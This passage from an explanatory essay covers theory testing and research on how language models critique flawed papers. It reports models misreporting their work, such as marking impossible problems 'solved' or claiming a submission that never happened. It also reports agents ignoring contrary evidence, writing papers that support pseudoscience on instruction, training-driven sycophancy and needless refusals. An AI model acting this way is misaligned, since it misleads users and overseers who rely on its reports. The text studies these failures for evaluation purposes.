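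A trial like this tests the paper's theory, not the council's decision. A 5% rise would pay for the programme at the costs assumed earlier, but reliably detecting a rise that small would take about 400 towns in each group, or fewer if researchers compared each town with its own past.

### Why a good fit says little

A user who has no trial to cite may cite the fit instead, since the tuned model matches the pilot town almost exactly. Roberts and Pashler's *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) argues that people should know three more things before such a match persuades them, and the listening model does badly on all three.

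Judging a fit requires knowing three things. The first is how much the theory could not have fitted. With three free multipliers, the model can reproduce any rise or fall. The second is how firmly the data rule out the alternatives. A single town's volunteering log may easily be off by a few tenths of an hour. The third is whether some other plausible result would have contradicted the theory. If volunteering in the pilot town had dropped to 1.6 hours, multipliers below 1 would have fitted that just as well. Roberts and Pashler say they know of no theory that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress. Vanpaemel (2020) says in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* that a fit strongly supports a theory only if the theory might plausibly have failed.

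Roberts and Pashler propose identifying which outcomes the theory rules out for all values of its parameters. This is possible even for the listening model. If each mechanism adds something, every multiplier is above 1, so towns with staff visits and a recruitment drive should do better than towns with visits alone. This prediction is the same whether the recruitment multiplier is 1.05 or 1.3, and it could turn out to be wrong.

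### When a failed prediction doesn't refute a theory

Refuting a theory is harder than Popper's account suggests. A theory usually implies an observation only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that the researchers carried out the study as planned. If the prediction fails, we can infer that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. Robinson, Williams and colleagues illustrate it in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* with the theory that coffee makes people alert. If coffee drinkers do worse at a game meant to measure alertness, the theory may be wrong, or coffee may make people jittery and the game may be a poor measure.

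Meehl thought the problem was worse in the social sciences. A physicist's theory of how a particle accelerator works is already well supported, and it draws largely on the same physics that the accelerator is used to test. But the listening theory doesn't help anyone judge whether residents log their hours honestly, or whether staff listen on visits or just hand out leaflets. If the trial fails, the user can blame dishonest logs or staff who didn't listen, and might be right.

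Mayo goes further and defends researchers who count a success in a theory's favour but discount a failure. Meehl had written that this looks like "heads I win, tails you lose", but Mayo's *Heads I win, tails you lose?* (2015) argues that it can be reasonable. If all the photographs from the 1919 eclipse had been as badly blurred as one set was, the astronomers would have reported no shift. This would have been poor evidence against Einstein, because such crude instruments would probably have missed a real shift. Mayo adds that once instruments could detect the bending reliably, a missing shift would have had to count against the theory. The councillor's numbers also give success more weight than failure, since a success multiplies the odds by 12 and a failure divides them by only 2.4.

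The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how scientists use this freedom to protect a theory's hard core by adjusting the auxiliary assumptions around it. He also thought that new research programmes deserve some leniency, because they may need years before they predict anything successfully. In a passage quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl says that defending a theory by adjusting its auxiliaries makes sense when the theory has "money in the bank". According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a theory earns this by predicting things that would be a very strange coincidence if the theory were false.

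Meehl's rule seems too strict, because it would never let researchers defend a young theory, which has had no time to build a track record. But the kind of leniency Lakatos had in mind only lets researchers keep working on an idea, and doesn't give the council a reason to spend £60,000 on one.

The same distinction helps with ideas that nobody can test yet. Mayo notes that no eclipse ever gave a precise measurement of the bending of light, and that precise ones came only with radio astronomy in the 1960s. Dismissing theories until someone could test them well would have meant rejecting general relativity for decades. Einstein's prediction specified the angle, 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge against 0.87 under Newton's theory, long before anyone had the instruments to measure it accurately. Better instruments would not make "Community coherence will deepen" easier to test, because it doesn't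 specify a result to measure.

Some ideas may be valuable even without that much precision. Meehl called most theories in the softer areas of psychology worthless, but he said he would take Freud's clinical observations over most people's statistical tests, even though Freud was one of Popper's main examples of non-science.

### What a critic may fairly ask for

These replies rule out some common demands. It isn't fair to insist on an exact number, or to expect the user to abandon the theory after a single failure. Nor does a theory have to have passed its test already if the paper presents it only as an idea worth testing. The listening paper claims much more than that, so a critic can ask its author for four things:

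- an outcome with a measure, a threshold, a date and a comparison group, written down before the data come in
- what the best rival explanation predicts for the same outcome, which should be different
- the excuses the user would accept for a failure, stated in advance and in a form that someone can check without knowing the result
- how the claims in the paper would change if the prediction failed and none of those excuses applied

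For the listening programme, a version that meets all four might have the council draw lots to choose five of ten towns to run the programme. The user would predict that after six months, average logged hours in those five will be at least 30% higher than in the other five. A general rise in volunteering, by contrast, would lift both groups equally. The trial counts only if staff have visited at least 70% of homes. If it counts and the gain is below 10%, the user will withdraw the claim that the programme more than doubles volunteering. A gain between 10% and 30% would leave the matter open, which is fine if the user says so beforehand.

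A critic could offer to draft this with the user. The third item matters most, because it allows for the Duhem-Quine problem and still rules out "resonance". The user can still say that the trial was unfair, but has to define what would make a trial unfair before seeing the result.

### How language models weigh hypotheses and evidence

To apply any of this, a language model has to judge how probable an observation is under rival theories and how far that observation should shift a belief. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this in biology with the EDB-Bio benchmark, which has about 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for testing. One hypothesis might be that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the model sees up to 16 results from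 other experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis held up in an experiment the model hasn't seen. Half of the hypotheses held up.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were reasonably good at ranking hypotheses. Given one that held up and one that didn't, Opus 5 would rate the right one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Their probabilities were much less useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the hypothesis held up and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Neither model scored significantly better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low. Telling models to start from 50% improved the probabilities a little but made the ranking worse.

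Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's belief. On average, all the models moved in the right direction, but the untrained ones moved too far. The worst was Qwen3, a small open model, when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale. If a model like that multiplied the odds by 12 after a successful listening trial, the justified factor would be about 1.4. The model would raise a 10% belief to 57%, when it should rise only to 13%. The two leading models overreacted less.

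The models were not very good at picking informative tests either. When asked which experiment to look at first, the best model gained 0.062 bits, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A procedure that calculated each experiment's expected gain, using probabilities from a model trained on the benchmark, gained 0.155 bits. The same sort of calculation separated the councillor's two predictions, and a critic could do it explicitly when suggesting a test to a user.

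EDB-Bio is easier to critique than a real submission because its evidence comes in tidy summaries and each hypothesis has a clear yes-or-no answer. None of its hypotheses uses a vague term like "resonance". A critic of the listening paper first has to notice that it makes no claim definite enough to assign a probability to.

A further question is whether models that do research themselves let evidence overturn their own ideas. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a system for making this visible. An agent running on GPT-5.5 studied which crystal structures a simulated material tends to adopt and why. It had to register each hypothesis with a starting probability and could change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It could call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or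 below. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief.

With the protocol, the agent changed its mind in both directions. It gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, later lowered that to 0.14 and judged the explanation refuted, then refuted a refined version too. But every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for ideas that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those ideas severely enough.

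Both readings have some support. Many of the hypotheses that started with high probabilities combined ones the agent had already tested, and the final rules correctly predicted structures for compounds it had not yet examined. But these combined hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the bar for "supported", and the agent itself decided whether each piece of evidence was trustworthy. Each of the three tasks had only 10 to 20 hypotheses, too few to settle the matter. Someone could settle it with Mayo's question, by planting a plausible but false hypothesis at 0.8 and checking whether the agent's tests caught it.

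Other evidence supports the less flattering reading, at least for agents without such a protocol. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 runs and found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the reasoning records, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. Those agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a language model labelled their reasoning. Newer work finds similar behaviour. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers reversed the evidence behind the correct answers to data-analysis tasks, and agents followed the reversed evidence in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the researchers removed the evidence altogether, agents often reported that the data no longer supported an answer and then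 gave the old one anyway. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents open research problems and also found that they accepted results despite contrary evidence.

An agent can also check other people's claims more carefully than its own. In the particle-detector study described earlier, Eulig gave five agents background that included a false statement about electrons. All five checked the statement against their data and rejected it. But one then defended its choice of measurement by claiming that muon arrival times naturally spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, when its own table gave 6.7. The study was small, and Eulig alone judged which explanations were wrong, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often.

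Eulig's check under neighbouring conditions is close to what Popper asked for, because the agent's explanation has to yield a prediction that could turn out false. A critic could test the listening paper's explanation in a similar way. If people volunteer more because staff listen to them, then volunteering should rise less after visits in which staff only hand out leaflets. An equal or larger rise would count against the explanation. A smaller rise would be consistent with it but wouldn't prove it, since residents may simply prefer longer visits.

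## How reliably current models catch these faults

Suppose the user pastes the listening paper into a new chat and asks whether it is ready for the town council. A useful critic has to notice that the 2.34 is just the product of three typed-in numbers, say so where the user will see it, and advise against sending the paper, rather than go on to tidy up the abstract. Models can do some of these things without the others.

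Nobody seems to have tested models on papers quite like this one. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as damaged machine-learning experiments, impossible mechanics problems and simulators with missing physics, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how a critic would handle the listening paper.

### Noticing a planted flaw

Many tests insert an error at a known place in sound work and check whether a model finds it. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two language models insert errors into papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, each error undermining one of the paper's main claims. Five models then read the 713 altered versions and listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage in its top ten 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the right passage in its top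 ten 21.5% of the time.

Those models date from 2025, and even they had help. They were told to look for errors, and wrong guesses didn't lower their scores, so a model could wrongly flag nine passages and still get full marks.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different task. They reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers, then changed one detail in each so that the experiment no longer properly supported its claim, which produced 1,858 pairs. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the change affected about 2% of the text. Each model compared the two versions twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the sounder one both times, so guessing would score 25%.

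Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of them, and counting those as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43%. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Choosing between two versions is much easier than searching a whole paper with nothing to compare it to, so the rise from 39% to 78% does not mean that ability doubled.

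Of the benchmark's eight kinds of flaw, "circular evaluation" is the closest to the listening paper's main fault. It is one of the rarer kinds and probably covers between 50 and 145 pairs, since the list appears to run from most to least common and places it between categories with 7.8% and 2.8% of the pairs. Ebadian and colleagues report accuracy by category only in a chart. They write that stronger models beat weaker ones in every category, but that the pattern among the best models is less clear. Even an exact score would be an uncertain guide to how well models critique simulations offered as evidence about the world, because the benchmark's items are plans for machine-learning experiments.

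Two of the other categories also cover mistakes the user could easily make. In a "measurement mismatch", the measure doesn't fit the claim, as with the engagement score that counted time talking to programme staff. "Data leakage" includes testing a method on data it has already used, much as the user did when they tuned the multipliers to the pilot town and then reported a close match.

The scores may understate how well models handle ordinary flaws, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some of the models found easy. They had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, and estimated that 86% of the benchmark's items contain a real and consequential flaw. Only 66% of the reviewed pairs that three strong models all missed had such a flaw. In some of the rest, reviewers thought the altered design was a reasonable alternative, so a model that preferred it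 hadn't clearly made a mistake.

In another respect, the scores overstate how well the models would do for a user, who has only one paper and no sound version to compare it with. When models rated each proposal separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 rated the original higher than the altered version in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse this way than when it saw the two together. A higher rating for the original also doesn't mean that the model would have objected to the altered version. It could have rated them 85 and 80, which both count as "sound" in the rating guide.

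### Noticing a flaw and excusing it

The models' written reasoning shows that they could spot the flaw in many of the pairs they got wrong. Sometimes a model chose the original when the two designs were shown in one order and the altered version when the order was swapped. In these cases, the stronger models' reasoning for the correct choice named the planted flaw more than 86% of the time.

Ebadian and colleagues sorted the reasoning behind wrong choices into seven patterns. In one, "specificity as rigor", a model treats added detail or openness as a sign of quality. For example, one model noted that a design leaked information it shouldn't have used, but called this "preferable to an unspecified procedure" because the design disclosed it. Other models accepted a flaw because it was common practice, or repeated the altered proposal's own justification for it. Some listed faults in both designs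 without identifying which was fatal.

Several of these habits could easily lead a critic to overrate the listening paper. For example, a critic that rewards specificity would give the paper credit for numbers that nobody measured.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when Ebadian and colleagues told them that one of the designs contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was. Opus 4.7 also improved noticeably when it first read separate reviews of the two designs that sorted their problems by severity, even though it was not told that either design had been altered.

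This makes some impressive results less relevant to the user. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) tested six models on a published paper that reported about 99% accuracy in recognising gestures from drone video. The data came from only six people, and the video frames had probably been divided at random, so that the same people appeared in both the training data and the test data. All six models identified the problem. But the prompt asked whether the results were free from data leakage, and the study included no sound paper for comparison, so the models might have reported leakage in a sound paper too.

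A user who asks "Is this ready for the council?" gives the model no hint that the effect may be written into the code. A user who knew enough to ask about that would already have done much of the critique.

### Saying so

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, studied the gap between noticing a fault and reporting it. They used a paired test, which shows a model a sound item and a nearly identical flawed one and scores its responses to both. Their 30 pairs were mechanics problems, and each flawed version changed one fact to make the situation physically impossible.

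One problem describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 millimetres, and the gauge reading in the sound version matches this. In the flawed version, the reading puts that end 2.84 millimetres below its starting position. The 14 models got no warning in the prompt that a problem might be impossible, but they had to end each reply with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve".

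Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol each rejected all 30 flawed problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, and Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Three other recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 flawed problems they saw between them. All 12 replies pointed out the flaw, but in 11 the model replaced the impossible fact with a workable one, solved the altered problem, and reported the original as "solved".

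Someone who read the whole reply would learn about the substitution, but a program that read only the status would not. In 5 of the 11 replies the substitution appeared only in the prose, so a program that read the full structured answer would also have missed it. A chatbot could similarly mention, in the fourth paragraph of its reply about the listening paper, that the multipliers are assumptions, and then write a polished summary for the council.

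Sonnet 5 failed differently. On 14 of the 30 flawed problems, it made a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from the result. In the beam problem, for example, it took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

Skill at mechanics didn't guarantee that a model would reject flawed problems. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones. A model that writes excellent Python may likewise fail to question the code's purpose.

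Results from a single run can also be misleading. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in another run with the same prompts about a day later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had made an unannounced change to the model or whether its results normally vary that much.

In another test, the status "flawed" replaced "cannot solve", and models had space to name and explain the defect. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 9 for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 solved only 19 of the 30 sound problems, down from 24, and wrongly rejected 2, up from none. So the answer format affects how often a model reports a flaw, and making flaws easier to report can worsen its results on sound problems.

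The test's 30 pairs come from only five types of problem, and 8 of the 12 replies that failed to reject a flaw concerned the beam, where it is natural for an engineer to ignore a faulty gauge. AI raters decided whether a reply had stated the flaw, and no human checked their decisions, though the counts of rejected problems don't depend on those ratings. The flaws are also unusually clear-cut, because a separate calculation can prove that the situation is impossible. A claim such as "listening makes people volunteer" can't be disproved that way.

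### Nonsense questions

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests how models respond to questions that make no sense. Its current version has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which use real terms but ask about something that doesn't exist or can't be worked out. These questions resemble the listening paper's prediction about what will happen "once resonance is reached". Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

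In spring 2026, Arena, which compares AI models, reported rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and Claude models took the first 11 places. The best OpenAI and Google results were both 48%. A May 2026 entry on the project's own page, *BullshitBench v2*, adds the chat version of GPT-5.5, which pushed back clearly on 34 questions and partly on 39, and accepted 27. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

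A methodology critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark mixes up detecting nonsense with a style of answering. A reply gets zero if it treats a made-up term as a metaphor and then answers the question. In one such reply, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is "not a standard legal term", then defined it and built a scoring system around it. A keyword search found explicit signs of detection in about 6% of the replies that the graders had marked as accepting the nonsense.

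The objection is fair, but partial credit for those replies would raise the average score only from 1.35 to 1.36 out of 2 for Anthropic's models and from 0.77 to 0.78 for OpenAI's. Even according to the critique, it is reasonable to score only what the user sees. A user who receives a scoring system for fiduciary intensity will probably believe that fiduciary intensity exists, whatever the model noticed while producing the reply.

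Arena also found that more reasoning time often didn't help models and made several model families worse. It suggests that training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they spend the extra reasoning on building an answer. Another explanation, from the critique, is that reasoning made replies from models other than Claude longer, and the graders mark a reply down if its answer outweighs its objection. The average increase was only 155 characters, though, so length may not fully explain the result.

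In the experiment-design test, more reasoning improved every model that Ebadian and colleagues tried at several reasoning settings. This result may differ from the one for nonsense questions because the models were asked which design was sounder, so they used the extra reasoning to compare faults. With a nonsense question, the model is asked for an answer instead, and a user who asks a chatbot to improve a paper is making a similar request.

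### Acting on it

An agent that runs experiments has to get a trustworthy result as well as point out problems. In SciResearch-Eval, the heating test described earlier, agents estimated a material's properties with a simulator that sometimes left out a piece of real physics. When it did, Weston and colleagues also recorded whether each agent's conclusion named the missing physics. The table gives results for three of the nine models at their default settings.

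| Model | Named the missing physics | 95% ranges that held the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 99% |

Models that diagnosed the problem more often also tended to give better answers, but a model could do one without the other. When Opus 5.5 named the missing physics, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained it 82% of the time even when Astra hadn't named the missing physics, because it had often run experiments in which that physics hardly mattered. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have overrated Opus and underrated Astra.

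The agents also had to predict one measurement they couldn't make. For Astra and the current Claude models, the result fell within the range they gave every time the simulator lacked physics, even when they were badly wrong about the material. Likewise, a correct forecast of next year's hours in the pilot town wouldn't show that the listening simulation's multipliers were right.

On the tasks with nothing wrong, about 30% of the total, every model typically gave narrow, accurate ranges, so general suspicion doesn't explain the good results. Agents could usually pick the right simulator from a list, but most failed to recognise when none of the options was right. Only three tasks tested this, though. A user's question about the listening paper is similar, because it offers a single model and doesn't mention that the whole approach might be wrong.

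More reasoning helped some models a great deal, so a model at its default setting may be a much weaker critic than it could be. At its second-highest setting, Opus 5.5 named the missing physics in 92% of runs, and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time. A typical run at that setting cost $1.54 instead of $0.14. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models showed no clear improvement at their highest settings.

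In 33 of 198 runs at the highest setting, Opus 5.5 reached the limit on how much text it could process and never submitted an answer. In 16 of those runs, it wrote that it had submitted one.

All of this evidence comes from one field, and from tasks where measurements can contradict the simulator. In those tasks, the simulator's errors leave a pattern in the data that an agent can find. The listening simulation has no such data, so nothing in its output looks wrong.

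### Agents told to support a claim

A model may also go along with a claim because someone has told it to. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested seven AI research agents with 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one about a perpetual motion machine, and instructed them to carry out a research project and write a full paper supporting each claim. The agents openly refused at most 4% of the time, and the best "resistance" score was 27.4%.

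The resistance score is 100 minus the average of three marks, for how well the paper is written, how faithfully it keeps to the claim, and how persuasively it presents the claim. The best agent's 27.4% is therefore not the share of claims it resisted. An agent that wrote an excellent paper refuting the claim, with 90 for quality and zero for the other two marks, would score 70. To score 100, it would have to write nothing or write very badly.

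The researchers then repeated the test on one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, with a neutral prompt that no longer told it to support the claim. The share of papers that abandoned or corrected the claim rose from 7.0% to 48.5%, and resistance rose from about 19% to about 50%. The quality of the writing hardly changed. Because the model and tools were the same, much of the original result reflects the agent following its instructions.

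Obedience explains only part of this result. Even with the neutral prompt, 51.5% of the papers didn't count as rejecting their claim. Some of these may have weakened it, since only papers with the lowest of five marks for preserving the claim counted as rejections. But the researchers chose these claims for their absurdity, so a careful agent with neutral instructions should have rejected nearly all of them.

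Agents stuck more closely to claims in physics, engineering and earth science than to mystical or mathematical ones. *PseudoBench* attributes this to the formulas and experimental language available for claims in those three fields. The listening paper is more plausible than a perpetual motion machine and reads like ordinary social science, so a critic has fewer surface clues that something is wrong.

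The results matter most for sessions in which the user and the chatbot wrote the paper together, because the user was then asking for support. They are weaker evidence of what a model will do when a user asks in a new chat whether the paper is right. The seven agents also ran on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are no longer the latest models.

### Why false alarms matter

A critic that objected to everything would catch every flaw, so judging a critic also requires knowing how often it reports faults in work that doesn't have them (false alarms). The harm false alarms do depends on what share of the submissions are flawed.

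Take a critic that catches 90% of flawed papers and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, and give it 100 papers.

| | If 80 are flawed | If 20 are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 72 | 18 |
| False alarms | 2 | 8 |
| Objections that are right | 97% | 69% |
| Papers passed as sound | 26 | 74 |
| Flawed papers among those passed | 8 (31%) | 2 (3%) |

An objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both cases, so it raises an 80% prior probability of a fault to 97% (odds of 4 to 1 become 36 to 1) and a 20% prior to 69% (odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4). The 80% might suit simulations from people who announce a scientific breakthrough after weeks with a chatbot, and the 20% might suit routine work from an experienced modelling group. Both priors are guesses, since nobody has counted how often the fault occurs in either group.

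When most papers are flawed, the critic's objections are reliable, but nearly a third of the papers it passes have a fault. When most are sound, its approval is reliable, but almost a third of its objections are wrong. A modeller who gets several wrong objections will probably stop reading the rest.

The problem grows when a critic checks for more than one fault. If it looks separately for circular simulations, invented numbers and empty predictions, with a 10% chance of a false alarm on each, 27% of sound papers will draw at least one false objection. With ten checks, it would be 65%. (This assumes that the errors are independent.)

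Most of these studies can't measure the false-alarm rate. BullshitBench, FLAWS and PseudoBench contain no sound items. Every pair in Tampered ML contains a sound design, but the model has to choose between the two designs, so it has no way to say that a design is fine.

Yang and Wang's test does measure how often models reject sound problems, and one model shows why that rate matters. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 10 of the 30 flawed problems, which looks better than the 7 that Opus 4.8 rejected in its first run. But gpt-oss-120b also rejected 14 of the 30 sound ones. Each time, it identified no flaw and objected only that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

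For most of the other models, false alarms were rare. In later runs with the original status options, Opus 4.8 caught 30% of the flawed problems and raised no false alarms. With "flawed" as an option, it caught all of them but wrongly rejected 2 of the 30 sound ones (about 7%). If 20% of submissions were flawed, a critic with the second set of rates would be right in 79% of its objections.

Thirty sound problems are too few to be sure of such rates. A model that raises false alarms on 10% of sound problems would still have about a 4% chance of raising none in 30, so a clean record doesn't firmly rule out a rate nearly that high. In the mostly sound group, a critic that catches 90% of flaws would be right every time it objected if it raised no false alarms, but only about 70% of the time if its false alarm rate were 10%.

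### The fault without a benchmark

Invented effect sizes, one of the three faults in the listening paper, have no direct benchmark. None of these studies scores whether a model requests a source for a number given without one. The estimation tests described earlier measure a different skill, how well models guess.

The other two faults have only partial tests. A single category of machine-learning experiments tests for circular simulations. For predictions that rule nothing out, BullshitBench includes meaningless terms and PseudoBench includes some unfalsifiable claims, but neither asks a model to pick out which predictions in a list could fail.

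A direct test of whether models catch invented numbers would be easy to build from two versions of the listening paper. One could take its 1.5 from a randomised trial in the same town and state the number of people and the comparison group. The other could give the same 1.5 with no source but be otherwise identical. A good critic would question the number only in the second version. Models may well do badly at this without a hint, because a precise number is the kind of detail they mistook for rigour in the experiment designs.

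## Why models stay silent about faults, or dismiss the user

A chatbot that can work out where the 2.34 comes from may still praise the listening paper, or dismiss it without looking at the 2.34. The user learns nothing about the simulation from either reply, and some remedies for undue praise make dismissal more likely.

### How training rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to score any response. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the people comparing responses are a little too fond of being agreed with, the chatbot can end up biased toward agreeing with users.

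In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of responses from one of Anthropic's preference datasets. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, then used a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. People also favoured truthful responses, so the pressure to agree competed with pressure to be accurate. The pressure to agree was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

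The same team then used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model used to train Claude 2. For each one, the model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception and a truthful reply that corrected it. When the truthful reply was a bare correction, the endorsement scored higher 95% of the time. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, though the endorsement still did so in 45% of the hardest cases. Such a reward model would probably score a warm review of the listening paper above a curt "this is circular". Compared with the curt reply, it would give a much higher score to one that showed how the three multipliers produce the 2.34.

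Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the last stage of training does to such a bias. In the idealised version of that stage, training multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential function of its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that before training, a model praises the listening paper in 20% of its replies and criticises it in the rest, and that the reward model always scores praise one point higher than criticism. Training then multiplies the odds of praise by e^β.

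| β | Replies that praise the paper |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

The reward model stays the same in this example, and stronger training on its one-point preference is enough to turn occasional praise into the usual reply. If criticism scored higher, the same formula would make praise rarer. If the model had never praised the paper, training would have no praise to amplify, so a model that is confident in its criticism is much safer than one that is unsure.

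Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Correction scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%. When they then had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

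They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will prefer a reply that shares it. They haven't tested this. The listening paper would be an extreme case, because the same person wrote the theory, asked the model for a verdict on it, and could then rate the answer.

More recent evidence suggests that human raters are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. In three preference datasets, the more agreeable response was chosen somewhat more often than it was rejected, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The most common result was a tie in agreeableness, and the margin was often largest when the user was right.

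The datasets differed most on false claims about morality or relationships. The margin for these claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study their differing values. This roughly fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, although the datasets differ in other ways.

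Developers also use language models as raters, which can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for desirable values. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values, and other copies on rubrics for the opposite values. The copies trained on the desirable values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the others. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how much of the sycophancy in commercial chatbots comes from rubrics.

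Preference training can't fully explain sycophancy either. Sharma, Tong and their co-authors found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

### Agreement and praise

Models seem to represent agreeing with a false claim separately from flattering the person who made it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in several open models. Their prompts had users make claims such as 18 − 12 = 5 about sums and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew. They found a direction in the space of activations for each behaviour by averaging the activations for responses that showed it and subtracting the average for responses that didn't.

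In its early layers, a model represented agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one almost identically. By the middle layers, the two representations were almost completely separate, even though the visible reply ("yes, that's right") could be the same. Praise had its own direction in the activations almost from the first layer. When Vennemeyer and colleagues shifted a model's activations along one of these three directions, the matching behaviour changed a lot and the other two hardly changed.

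A developer could therefore stop a model from endorsing false claims without reducing its flattery. Such a model might spend its first paragraph praising the paper's framework as elegant and rigorous, then correctly tell the user that the three multipliers are assumptions. A user who wants good news will probably remember the praise more than the criticism.

Another study by the same group measured when praise becomes excessive. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, scored how much a reply praised the user and subtracted the amount that was warranted, given the quality of the contribution and the ability one would expect of that user. Anything left over counted as excess. Praise for solving 5 + 5 can be fine for a small child and excessive for a professor of mathematics. These are the shares of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies that contained excessive praise:

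| User's contribution | Automated measure | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 41.9% | 29.6% |
| Answers to economics questions | 1.3% | 3.8% |

The contrast is smaller in the human annotations but still large, about eightfold instead of thirtyfold. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of its replies on moral reasoning and in none on economics.

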